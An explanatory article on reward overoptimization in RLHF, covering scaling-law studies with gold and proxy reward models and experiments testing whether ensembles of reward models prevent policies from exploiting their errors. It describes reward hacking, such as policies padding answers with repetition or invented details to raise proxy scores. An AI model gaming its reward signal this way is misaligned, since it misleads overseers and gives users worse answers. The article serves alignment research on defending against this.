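# Does averaging reward models prevent reward overoptimization? The experiments and what they imply for Bayesian arguments

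## Reward overoptimization and the ensemble mean as a stand-in for a posterior mean

Developers turn a pretrained language model into an assistant partly by using human judgments. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to score any response. The developers then train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

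The score is only a proxy for what people want. Raising it improves responses up to a point, after which the score keeps rising but quality, as people or a more trusted model would judge it, falls. This is called reward overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

One remedy is to train several reward models and optimize their average, in the hope that errors peculiar to one model will partly cancel. Researchers have been testing this on language models since 2023. The average also looks like a rough version of the posterior mean, the quantity that an agent with Bayesian uncertainty about its goal would maximize, and there is an argument that such an agent would avoid overoptimization. Whether the experiments bear on that argument depends on what is being averaged.

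### From comparisons to a score

Nearly all of this work trains reward models under the Bradley-Terry model of choice. For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, a reward function r implies that the annotator prefers y₂ with probability

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable, which means maximizing the average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset, with y⁺ the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ the other.

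This formula depends only on differences between scores for the same prompt, so the data do not constrain the overall level of the scores for any one prompt. This doesn't matter with a single reward model, but it becomes a nuisance with several.

### Two ways to optimize it

Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means more optimization pressure. To put that pressure on a scale, researchers use the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀ to the optimized policy π,

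KL(π‖π₀) = E[log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))], with y sampled from π,

in units called nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π concentrates on responses that π₀ would rarely produce.

Researchers long used the formula KL = log n − (n−1)/n for best-of-n, which gives about 5.9 nats at n = 1,000. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n can at best return the better output every time, so the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. That is usually true of long free-form answers, so older plots that use the formula for the horizontal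 axis are mostly sound.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The usual objective is

maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · KL(π‖π₀),

where λ sets the price of moving away from the starting policy. The standard algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy in many small steps. In theory the optimum has a simple form: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ). A real PPO run may stop well short of it.

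### The gold-proxy design

Measuring overoptimization with people takes a lot of work, because someone has to judge fresh responses at every level of optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels and kept the rest for validation. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and measured the gold reward throughout.

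In one of their examples, the question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and the proxy had 12 million parameters. The best of 10 samples by proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a passage about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Gold scores on single questions are erratic like this, and the regular pattern appears only in the average over many questions.

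For that average Gao and colleagues fitted two curves. With d = √KL and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, they are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β take different values for each method and each proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives the KL at which gold reward peaks: (α/2β)² for best-of-n and exp(2(α/β − 1)) for reinforcement learning. The paper plots the coefficients and prints no values for them, so a number can only illustrate. With α/β = 3, the best-of-n peak would come at 2.25 nats, or roughly the best of 25 samples, and the reinforcement learning peak at about 55 nats. (One caption in the paper gives α/2β as the maximum gold score. That is the position of the maximum in d; its height is α²/4β.) The formulas also imply a point of no gain. At four times the peak KL for best-of-n, and at e² or about 7.4 times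 for reinforcement learning, the policy is back to the gold reward it started with, and beyond that it is worse than no optimization at all.

The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000. Only then did they test it up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and it predicted the results well. The reinforcement learning curve is less reliable near the origin, where its slope is infinite, and the researchers do not believe it holds there.

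Larger proxies had smaller β, so gold reward peaked later and higher. More data also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies learned almost nothing. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so KL can be used to compare two reward models under one method but not to compare the methods. In the comments on the LessWrong post *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one author said they used KL mostly because earlier work had. A KL penalty during training did not improve the gold reward at a given KL. It acted like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their training settings.

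Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy reward equals the gold reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. The expected gold reward at a given proxy score then rises with that score, with slope Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)). Noise of this kind makes expected gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy score, but never makes it fall. Averaging over models with independent noise would shrink Var(Z) and steepen the slope. The observed fall in gold reward must therefore have another cause, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to responses leaving the region covered by the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy can keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

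The gold-proxy design measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people actually want. The researchers who proposed it acknowledged this limit. They also worried that the proxy and gold models, being similar networks, might make correlated errors that human judges would not share.

The 2022 experiments used GPT-3-era models, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, but the basic pattern has held up in later work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's judgments as the gold reward, reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reran the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model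 and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. By this result, the amount of optimization worth doing grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Their theoretical upper bound also applies however one uses the comparisons, which would include training five reward models on them instead of one. An ensemble can use the same data more efficiently, but it cannot exceed the bound. However, the bound comes from a stylized model in which the rewards of different responses are independent. The stylized model also leaves out the fact that real reward models start from pretrained networks, which already carry some information about what makes a good answer.

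### Four ways to combine scores

Given k reward models r₁, …, rₖ, there are several ways to make one score out of theirs:

- Ensemble mean: m(x, y) = (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- Median: the middle value of r₁(x, y), …, rₖ(x, y)
- Worst-case rule: minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- Variance-penalized rule: m(x, y) − λ · (1/k) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x, y) − m(x, y))²

In the last of these, λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized and is unrelated to the λ of the KL penalty. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean with the worst-case and variance-penalized rules. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) also tried the median, and it subtracted the standard deviation instead of a multiple of the variance.

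The rules can disagree completely. These are invented scores from three reward models for four responses to one prompt, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Median | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.0 | **1.20** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.39 |
| B | −0.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | **1.5** | −0.6 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.7 | **0.6** | 0.70 |
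| D | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.4 | **0.83** |

Every response wins once. Even the choice between variance and standard deviation matters, because C beats D by 0.62 to 0.53 if one subtracts a full standard deviation instead.

Response A shows why Coste and colleagues do not count the mean as a conservative rule. It has the highest mean only because one model scored it 3.0. If that score is a mistake, the policy will learn to produce more responses like A, even though the other two models scored it low. The worst-case rule is safe as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. But the scores alone are not enough to tell whether the 3.0 is correct. If it is, and the two low scores are wrong, the cautious rules reject the best of the four responses.

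### What averaging assumes about units

All four rules treat a point from one model as equal to a point from another. But Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences between scores within a prompt, so two models can rank every response identically and still score the same response five points apart.

Adding 5 to all of model 1's scores in the table raises every mean by 5/3, so the order does not change. The reinforcement learning optimum does not change either, because a constant for a given prompt cancels when the probabilities are normalized. Under the worst-case rule, however, the winner changes from C to B, because model 1 is now never the lowest and model 2's scores determine the result. The median becomes model 3's score, and A wins. The winner under the variance-penalized rule changes from D to B, because the rule treats the constant as disagreement between the models.

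Eisenstein and colleagues called the median and minimum "meaningless" when each reward model's scores can be shifted by a different constant for each prompt. In training, they added a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))², which pulls each pair's average score towards zero. Gao and colleagues shifted each reward model so that the starting policy's average reward was zero. This is enough for comparing curves, but a single shift per model does not remove a constant that varies from prompt to prompt.

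Differences in range, by contrast, damage the mean. If model 2's scores are multiplied by ten, the ensemble mean ranks the responses B, D, C, A, which is model 2's own order. In principle the Bradley-Terry formula prevents this, since a one-point lead means a 73% chance of being preferred for every model. In practice a model trained on noiseless labels can keep raising its likelihood by stretching its scores, as long as it orders the pairs correctly, and two training runs may not stretch them equally. Gao and colleagues corrected the scale of their proxies on validation data after the experiments. That timing is harmless for best-of-n with one reward model, because stretching does not change which response comes first, but an ensemble's scores have to be corrected before they are averaged.

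The range of the scores also affects the relative strength of the KL penalty, since doubling all scores has the same effect as halving λ in the reinforcement learning objective. Where reward models disagree, their average typically varies less across responses than their individual scores do, so at the same λ the policy tends to stay closer to its starting point with an ensemble. In a comparison at equal λ, an improvement that seems to come from averaging can therefore be due to a stronger relative penalty. Plotting gold reward against KL helps distinguish the two.

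### The posterior mean

In the Bayesian picture there is no single trained reward model. Each setting θ of the parameters is a hypothesis about what people want, with a reward function r_θ and a prior probability p(θ). The comparison data D then give each hypothesis a posterior probability p(θ|D), proportional to p(θ) times the Bradley-Terry probability of all the recorded choices. The posterior mean reward of a response is

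r̄(x, y) = ∫ r_θ(x, y) p(θ|D) dθ.

An agent that maximizes expected reward needs only the function r̄. Expectations can be taken in either order, so the expected reward of a policy, averaged over the hypotheses, equals the average of r̄ over the policy's responses. Once r̄ is fixed, it doesn't matter how widely the hypotheses disagree about a response, at least if the agent will receive no further evidence about θ. So among the four rules, only the ensemble mean corresponds to maximizing expected reward. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules add an aversion to uncertainty that is not part of expected reward.

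The integral is out of reach for a neural network, but k independent draws θ₁, …, θₖ from the posterior would give an estimate:

r̄(x, y) ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ r_θᵢ(x, y).

The estimate is unbiased for any response chosen in advance, and its variance is the posterior variance divided by k. With five draws and a posterior standard deviation of 1, the typical error is about 0.45. But an optimizer searches for responses with high scores, and some of those it finds will be ones for which the five draws happen to be too high. A small ensemble can therefore be exploited even if its members are perfect draws from the posterior.

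The average can also be read as a weighted sum over a short list of candidate models. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) writes the ensemble mean as Σᵢ wᵢμᵢ, where μᵢ is the prediction of model i and wᵢ is its probability. Usually each of the k models gets weight 1/k. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) points out that equal weights amount to assuming that all the trained models have the same posterior probability. This assumption can fail because some solutions are much more probable than others. Several training runs may also end in the same solution, which then counts more than once.

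Reward ensembles average raw scores, whereas most writing on Bayesian neural networks concerns the posterior predictive distribution, which is an average of predicted probabilities. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) gives its standard form. The two kinds of average can favor different responses. Suppose three models give response y₂ leads of 6, −2 and −2 points over y₁. The average lead is +0.67, so y₂ wins on mean reward. But the average probability that an annotator prefers y₂ is only 41%, so y₁ wins on predicted preference. An agent that maximizes expected reward should average raw scores, provided that they measure value on a common scale. Evidence that ensembles predict well in the ordinary sense does not automatically apply to reward ensembles.

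All of this assumes that a few networks trained from different random seeds can be treated as draws from p(θ|D), which is disputed. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) defends reading an ensemble as an approximate Bayesian average. *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) reports a common presumption that the resemblance is ad hoc, then argues against it.

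## The first controlled test, with a gold reward model as judge

Coste and colleagues ran what they call the first study of ensembles as a defense against overoptimization in language model fine-tuning. They kept the gold-proxy design of Gao and colleagues, replaced OpenAI's closed models with public ones, and added a condition in which a quarter of the training labels are wrong. They argue mainly for the worst-case and variance-penalized rules and treat the ensemble mean as a third option. The mean often did worse than the other two, so the paper's main findings don't always apply to it.

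### Five reward models from one pretrained network

The policy was the 1.4-billion-parameter model from Pythia, a public suite of language models. To make the proxies, the researchers took other copies of Pythia models and replaced the final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. The resulting reward models had 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For the gold reward, they used a 7-billion-parameter model of human preferences from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for simulating human feedback.

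After fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, the policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers kept one copy of this dataset unchanged and swapped the labels on 25% of the pairs, or about 11,500, in a second copy. The proxies trained on these comparisons were 60 to 75% accurate on held-out pairs.

An ensemble consisted of five proxies of the same size, trained on the same data with the same settings. They started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the new scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Such a set is called a fine-tune ensemble. The researchers could have made the members more varied by training each on a different part of the data, but they decided against it because reward models trained on less data were worse.

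They ran best-of-n on 1,000 prompts up to n = 12,500, which is a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats by the usual formula. Generating and scoring the responses took about 700 hours of A100 GPU time. To get a whole curve from one batch of N responses per prompt, they sorted each batch from lowest to highest proxy score. The response in position i has the highest proxy score in a random subset of size n with probability C(i−1, n−1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, with four responses and n = 2, the top response wins half the time, the second a third of the time and the third a sixth of the time. Weighting the gold scores by these probabilities gives the expected gold reward for every n. At n = 12,500, only the response with the highest proxy score counts for each prompt.

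The PPO runs lasted 3,000 steps, or 6,000 in an extra run for the 1.3B reward models, against which the policy improved more slowly. For PPO, the researchers estimated the KL divergence as E[½(log(π/π₀))²]. This is close to the true value while π and π₀ are similar, but it can be far off once they diverge. If the log-ratio were 20 for every response, the true KL would be 20 nats and the estimate would be 200. This makes the paper's PPO KL distances, most of them below 150, hard to compare with those in other papers.

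### Best-of-n: large gains, and a decline under the mean

With 44M reward models and correct labels, all three rules ended about 30% above the average gold reward of the five single models. With flipped labels, the margin was up to about 75%, though the abstract says 70%. The mean did as well as the conservative rules by this measure, but with flipped labels its gold reward peaked and then fell before n = 12,500. Coste and colleagues saw no such fall under the other two rules.

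The fall seems to have been small. At n = 12,500, the responses chosen by the mean still had a higher gold score than those chosen by a single model on 57.8% of prompts, and the figures for the other rules were almost the same. The table shows the percentage of comparisons with single reward models that each rule won. The variance penalty uses λ = 0.5.

| Reward models | Labels | Method | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalized |
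|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | correct | best-of-n | 54.9 ± 0.9 | 57.1 ± 0.6 | 57.2 ± 0.9 |
| 44M | 25% flipped | best-of-n | 57.8 ± 1.3 | 58.3 ± 0.8 | 58.2 ± 1.0 |
| 7M | 25% flipped | best-of-n | 57.7 ± 1.4 | 58.8 ± 1.4 | 61.3 ± 1.4 |
| 1.3B | 25% flipped | best-of-n | 72.3 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 0.8 |
| 44M | correct | PPO | 58.1 ± 3.3 | 59.4 ± 3.3 | 60.2 ± 3.4 |
| 44M | 25% flipped | PPO | 60.2 ± 3.5 | 62.2 ± 2.9 | 63.0 ± 3.1 |
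| 7M | 25% flipped | PPO | 50.8 ± 3.4 | 57.9 ± 3.7 | 59.0 ± 3.7 |
| 1.3B | 25% flipped | PPO | 56.2 ± 3.5 | 62.9 ± 2.9 | 63.1 ± 3.2 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across the five single models that each rule was compared with. They don't measure how the results would change with a newly trained ensemble, and the paper describes only one ensemble for each size and type of label. A difference of half a point, as in the second row, therefore doesn't show that either rule is better. The variance-penalized rule is ahead of the mean in every row, though, and in best-of-n the gap is widest for the smallest reward models. With 1.3B models, the mean beat the worst-case rule.

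Win rates have an advantage over the percentage gains because they depend only on which of two scores is higher. A 75% gain in gold reward depends on where zero lies on the gold model's scale, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix. However, win rates count a narrow loss the same as a large one.

The results with correct labels are weak evidence that averaging prevents overoptimization. Coste and colleagues report that overoptimization was hard to observe in best-of-n within their computing budget, and that they used flipped labels to bring it out when reproducing the results of Gao and colleagues. If single models barely overoptimize in this range, we learn little from seeing that their average doesn't either. The conservative rules showed no overoptimization with flipped labels, but this experiment couldn't distinguish a rule that removed the peak from one that only moved it from 6 nats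 to 10.

The single-model baseline also averages over models that behaved differently. With flipped labels, some of the five 44M models overoptimized and others did not, although they differed only in their seeds. Validation loss did not predict which ones would overoptimize. In the training runs with correct labels, the model with the highest loss was not among those that overoptimized. So a developer who trains one reward model risks getting one that overoptimizes without the usual checks revealing it, and an ensemble reduces that risk. But beating the average single model does not show that an ensemble beats the best one.

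### PPO: the mean needs a stronger KL penalty

In PPO without a KL penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it, and they ended with a higher gold reward than either the mean or a single model. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, stopped the decline in gold reward without noticeably hurting performance. When labels were flipped, a single model needed a weight of 0.2 to stop the decline, which kept the policy so close to its starting point that it missed much of the possible improvement.

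For the main comparison, Coste and colleagues chose the penalty that gave each method its best final gold reward. With correct labels, this was 0.01 for every method. With flipped labels, it was 0.1 for the mean and 0.01 for the others. The mean's 60.2% win rate with 44M models and flipped labels therefore comes from a run with ten times the penalty used for the other methods.

Single models also did best at a penalty of 0.01, which is a little odd because they overoptimize there. Presumably a stronger penalty lowered their gold reward more than the overoptimization did. The mean benefited from a stronger penalty, so its different setting doesn't make it worse than a single model, but it does show that averaging had not removed the need for other protection. The researchers could pick these settings only because they had the gold reward. A developer without one would have to guess the right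 penalty, and a wrong guess appears to do more harm with the mean than with the conservative rules.

The size of the reward models also mattered. With 7M models, the mean won 50.8% of comparisons, which is about chance, while the worst-case rule won 57.9% and the variance-penalized rule won 59.0%. With 1.3B models, the mean won 56.2%, the worst-case rule 62.9%, and the variance-penalized rule 63.1%. Averaging very small reward models therefore barely helped PPO, but it did help best-of-n, where the mean won 57.7%. The mean may have done better there because best-of-n only chooses among the starting model's own responses.

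### What the members' disagreement suggests

To find out why the mean did worse in PPO, Coste and colleagues tracked the variance of the five scores on the policy's responses during training. With correct labels, the variance almost tripled under the mean and rose only a little under the variance-penalized rule. With flipped labels, it started much higher, then rose by a factor of about 2.5 under the mean and by about 20% under the variance-penalized rule, which in this test had λ = 0.1. The researchers take this as a hint that the policy exploits whichever ensemble member is currently overrating its responses, and that the penalty prevents this.

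Suppose five members give a response the same score, and the policy finds a variation that one of them overrates by d points while the other four scores don't change. The mean rises by d/5 and the variance by 4d²/25. Under the ensemble mean, the policy always gains more from a bigger mistake. With λ = 0.5, the variance-penalized score changes by d/5 − 0.08d², which is highest at d = 1.25 and negative beyond d = 2.5. With λ = 0.1, the change is highest at d = 6.25 and negative beyond d = 12.5, so the policy can still gain from a moderate mistake but not from a huge one. If all five members overrate the variation by d, the variance doesn't change and the score rises by the full d under every rule.

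The variance rises only a little under the variance penalty, partly because PPO was directly rewarded for keeping it low. The rise under the mean is more informative because that rule neither rewards nor penalizes disagreement. Even so, members tend to disagree more about any unfamiliar response, whether or not the disagreement causes the policy to go wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that the members' scores alone cannot reveal an error that all of them share. So although the variance curves can support an explanation based on individual errors, they can't rule out shared ones.

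All three rules used the same five reward models, so optimization could exploit any shared error under all three. Yet in best-of-n with flipped labels, only the mean declined. This suggests that its decline came largely from individual models' errors, which averaging over five members had diluted but not removed. The inference has a gap, because a rule that avoids disagreement also tends to avoid unfamiliar responses, where shared errors may be more common too. If the inference is right, the mean failed here partly because five members are too few, which would be a fault of the five-member estimate and little evidence against the posterior mean it approximates.

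### More members and longer training

Coste and colleagues varied the number of members and found a gap in final gold reward between three and four, but little gain beyond four or five. (*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites them for the claim that going from three to four or five brings no gain, which is not quite what they found.) The plateau does not show that five members are enough to remove individual errors. If those errors are independent, the typical error left in the mean is 58% of a single model's with three members, 50% with four and 45% with five. The fifth member therefore reduces the error only slightly, and halving what remains would take 20 members in total.

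The advantage of ensembles persisted with larger and smaller training sets and with 35% of labels flipped. The variance-penalized rule worked about equally well with several values of λ.

The researchers also extended PPO to 10,000 steps, using 44M models, flipped labels and a KL weight of 0.01. The ensemble runs stayed stable, and they concluded that performance would remain close to optimal "no matter how far the model is optimized". That claim is broader than the experiment supports, because with a fixed KL weight the objective has a definite optimum, and once the policy is near it, further steps add little optimization pressure. The long run is good evidence that the optimum for that weight is safe with these reward models. Testing the ensemble under much stronger optimization would require lowering the weight or removing the penalty, and without a penalty even the conservative rules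 showed some overoptimization.

### The sample answers

The paper prints the final policies' answers to two prompts, one of which asks for the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained with PPO against a single reward model named Seattle-Tacoma International and then repeatedly called it a major hub. Coste and colleagues see this as a clear case of overoptimization, in which the reward model had learned to give long answers higher scores whatever they contained. The policies trained against ensembles gave shorter, less repetitive answers.

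They were not more accurate. Seattle-Tacoma Airport is about 14 miles from the center of Seattle. The PPO policy trained with the worst-case rule put it 43 miles away, and the one trained with the variance penalty put it about 70 miles east of the city and said it could be reached by ferry. The PPO policy trained with the mean chose Boeing Field, which is closer to the center, but placed it 35 miles away and listed several major airlines that supposedly fly there. Best-of-n with the variance penalty gave 23.7 miles and a journey of almost two and a half hours.

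The other prompt asks for an analogy to explain cloud computing. Against a single reward model, PPO produced one sentence after another beginning "It is the cloud that is". With the variance penalty, the policy reasonably compared the cloud to a library, but then repeated several times that users can get their data quickly and easily, which looks like a milder form of the same fault. Two prompts can't establish how common the fault is, and the researchers offer them only as a brief illustration. They describe the answers from the conservative rules as strong. The answers may be strong by the gold model's standards, but a gold model of this size probably can't check how far an airport is from a city, and a policy can raise its score with invented details.

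### The limits of one gold model and one set of labels

Every number in the study depends on this one gold model. In one respect it is a better judge than Gao and colleagues' gold model, which came from the same family as its proxies. Dubois and colleagues used LLaMA 7B, while the proxies here are Pythia models, so the gold model and the proxies have less in common. But Dubois and colleagues collected their human preferences on responses written by a fine-tuned LLaMA. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the gold model had to score responses from a much smaller Pythia policy, and optimization pushed those responses further and further from ordinary text. The gold model may therefore fail to detect some overoptimization.

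A policy of 1.4 billion parameters is also tiny by the standards of late 2026, and stronger policies may find errors in the reward models that this one could not. Coste and colleagues asked for replications with larger models and other datasets. Later experiments, including those of Eisenstein and colleagues, found less complete protection against overoptimization.

The rate of flipped labels is realistic. Dubois and colleagues found that human annotators agree with each other about 66% of the time. Their simulated annotators flip 25% of choices at random, and without such variability the simulation gave misleading results about overoptimization. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites studies that estimate 20 to 40% of pairs in open preference datasets are corrupted. Random flipping remains a standard way to simulate this noise, according to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian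 Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026).

The pattern of the errors is less realistic. Random flips are as likely on easy pairs as on close ones, and they favor no particular kind of response. People presumably disagree more about close pairs, and they can have consistent biases, such as a preference for confident or detailed answers. Every member would learn the same consistent bias, whereas random flips tend to cancel out in a large enough dataset. This experiment may therefore understate the errors that members trained on human labels would share.

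Even random flips could produce some shared error here, because all five members trained on the same 11,500 wrong labels. If several of these labels happen to favor the same kind of bad response, every member may learn to overrate it, and averaging would not help. This is an inference from the design, which Coste and colleagues did not test. A test could flip a different random 25% of the labels for each member. If that ensemble did better, the shared flips caused part of the original ensemble's error. The new ensemble would also have an unfair advantage, however, because a majority vote over five independently flipped labels is wrong only about 10% of the time. A developer with one set of human labels can't get that advantage by training more reward models on that set.

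## Ensembles that differ in pretraining, tested on human preferences

In the ensembles that Coste and colleagues tested, all five members started from the same pretrained network, so they may have shared mistakes that averaging can't remove. The preference labels also came from a gold reward model instead of people. Eisenstein and colleagues changed both conditions in a 2023 paper, revised in 2024. They pretrained five separate networks at each of three sizes and trained most of their reward models on human comparisons. The ensemble mean usually beat a single reward model, and usually did better still when the members were pretrained separately. But the policies still found ways to exploit the whole ensemble for high scores.

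### The suspicion about shared pretraining

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that disagreement among the members of a fine-tune ensemble about a pair of summaries only weakly predicted the ensemble's error. To measure that error exactly, they trained an oracle model on a full set of human comparisons and used its predictions to label the ensembles' training data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with 3 members to 0.36 with 42, the highest they found, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Using disagreement to choose which comparisons people should label next worked no better than choosing at random.

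Giving each ensemble member its own random half of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspected that reward models stay close to the pretrained network they start from, and therefore to each other, so they suggested training several language models from scratch.

Their ensembles' average predictions were still well calibrated: summaries with a 70% predicted chance of winning a comparison won about 70% of the time. So the poor disagreement estimates are mainly a problem for the variance-penalized rule, which depends on them. The ensemble mean has a different problem if the members are nearly identical, because averaging then has few individual errors to cancel.

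### Twenty-five reward models for each task and size

Eisenstein and colleagues used the base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion) sizes of T5, a family of Google language models. At each size they pretrained five networks on the same corpus of web text, each with a different random seed that determined its initial weights and which text it saw. No run got through the whole corpus, so the five networks learned from different samples of it.

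They then fine-tuned each network five times for each task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble consists of five models with different pretraining seeds. The fine-tune ensembles come from the same pool, so comparing the two kinds isolates the effect of the pretraining seed.

There were three tasks:

- **Reddit summaries.** People had compared summaries of Reddit posts.
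- **Helpful dialogue.** People had compared possible next turns of an AI assistant in a conversation. Of the 44,000 examples, half went to the reward models and half to the policy.
- **Factual summaries.** The policy summarized news articles, and the reward model scored whether the summary followed from the article. This reward model learned from labels on single examples, so the problem of arbitrary constants in Bradley-Terry scores doesn't arise.

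The policy for both kinds of summary was a 770-million-parameter T5 model. For dialogue, which needs more background knowledge, it was PaLM-2-XXS, from Google's PaLM 2 family. All of these models are small by the standards of late 2026.

Eisenstein and colleagues ran best-of-n with n up to 64 for Reddit summaries and 32 for dialogue. At n = 64 the KL divergence is at most about 3.2 nats, far less than the 8.4 nats that Coste and colleagues reached. Eisenstein and colleagues also ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several KL penalties. Coste and colleagues instead tracked KL and reward during a run, which Eisenstein and colleagues object to because a half-finished run may not have reached the best reward possible at its current KL.

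Two models, rather than people, rated the final responses. One was a T5-XXL reward model, which the researchers fine-tuned on the same data as the smaller reward models and which serves as the gold model here. Its accuracy on held-out Reddit comparisons was 79.5%, compared with 71.4% for the XL models, but its lead on dialogue was small, at 71.5% to 69.2%. The other was PaLM 2 Large, which was prompted to choose the better of two responses and had no exposure to the preference data.

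### Equally accurate models with different favorites

The 25 reward models for each task had nearly the same accuracy on held-out data. At the XL size, the standard deviation was 0.8 percentage points on Reddit comparisons and 0.6 on dialogue. Validation accuracy would therefore have given a developer little reason to choose one over another.

The reward models disagreed when the researchers used them to select responses. In the next table, one XL model selects the best of n Reddit summaries. That model, others with the same pretraining, and others with a different pretraining then score the selected summary. The last two columns show how often a second model would have selected the same summary.

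| n | Score by selecting model | Score, same pretraining | Score, different pretraining | Same choice, same pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 74% | 62% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 57% | 40% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 43% | 26% |

Eisenstein and colleagues call this underspecification. The training data and procedure determine how a reward model behaves on familiar examples, but its behavior on other examples depends on the random seed. The effect grows with optimization pressure. At n = 4, the reward model used for selection scored the chosen response 0.27 points higher than models with a different pretraining did, and at n = 64 the difference was 0.53.

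Between n = 1 and n = 64, the summaries' scores rose by 2.21 points on the reward model that selected them. The gain was 0.25 points smaller on models with the same pretraining, and another 0.28 smaller on models with a different pretraining. The remaining 1.68 points, about three quarters of the apparent gain, persist even when the pretraining differs. Some of this is presumably real improvement and some is error the models share, but these scores can't separate the two. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that models with the same pretraining overestimate the true reward. The comparison shows only that these models give higher scores than models with a different pretraining, whose scores may also be too high.

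Whether pretraining mattered more than fine-tuning depended on the model size and the task. For base-size models on Reddit summaries at n = 64, changing the fine-tuning seed lowered the score by 0.08 points, and changing the pretraining too lowered it by a further 0.21. For XL models on the same task, the two effects were nearly equal. For XL models on dialogue, fine-tuning had the larger effect, at 0.20 points compared with 0.13 for pretraining. So a fine-tune ensemble may not miss much when its members are larger, although three sizes and two tasks are too few to establish a trend.

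Fine-tuning can make reward models disagree even when it leaves the pretrained network unchanged. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share a frozen Gemma-2B-IT network and differ only in their scoring layers. Their scores for the same response varied substantially, and constant offsets between the models could not explain all of the variation.

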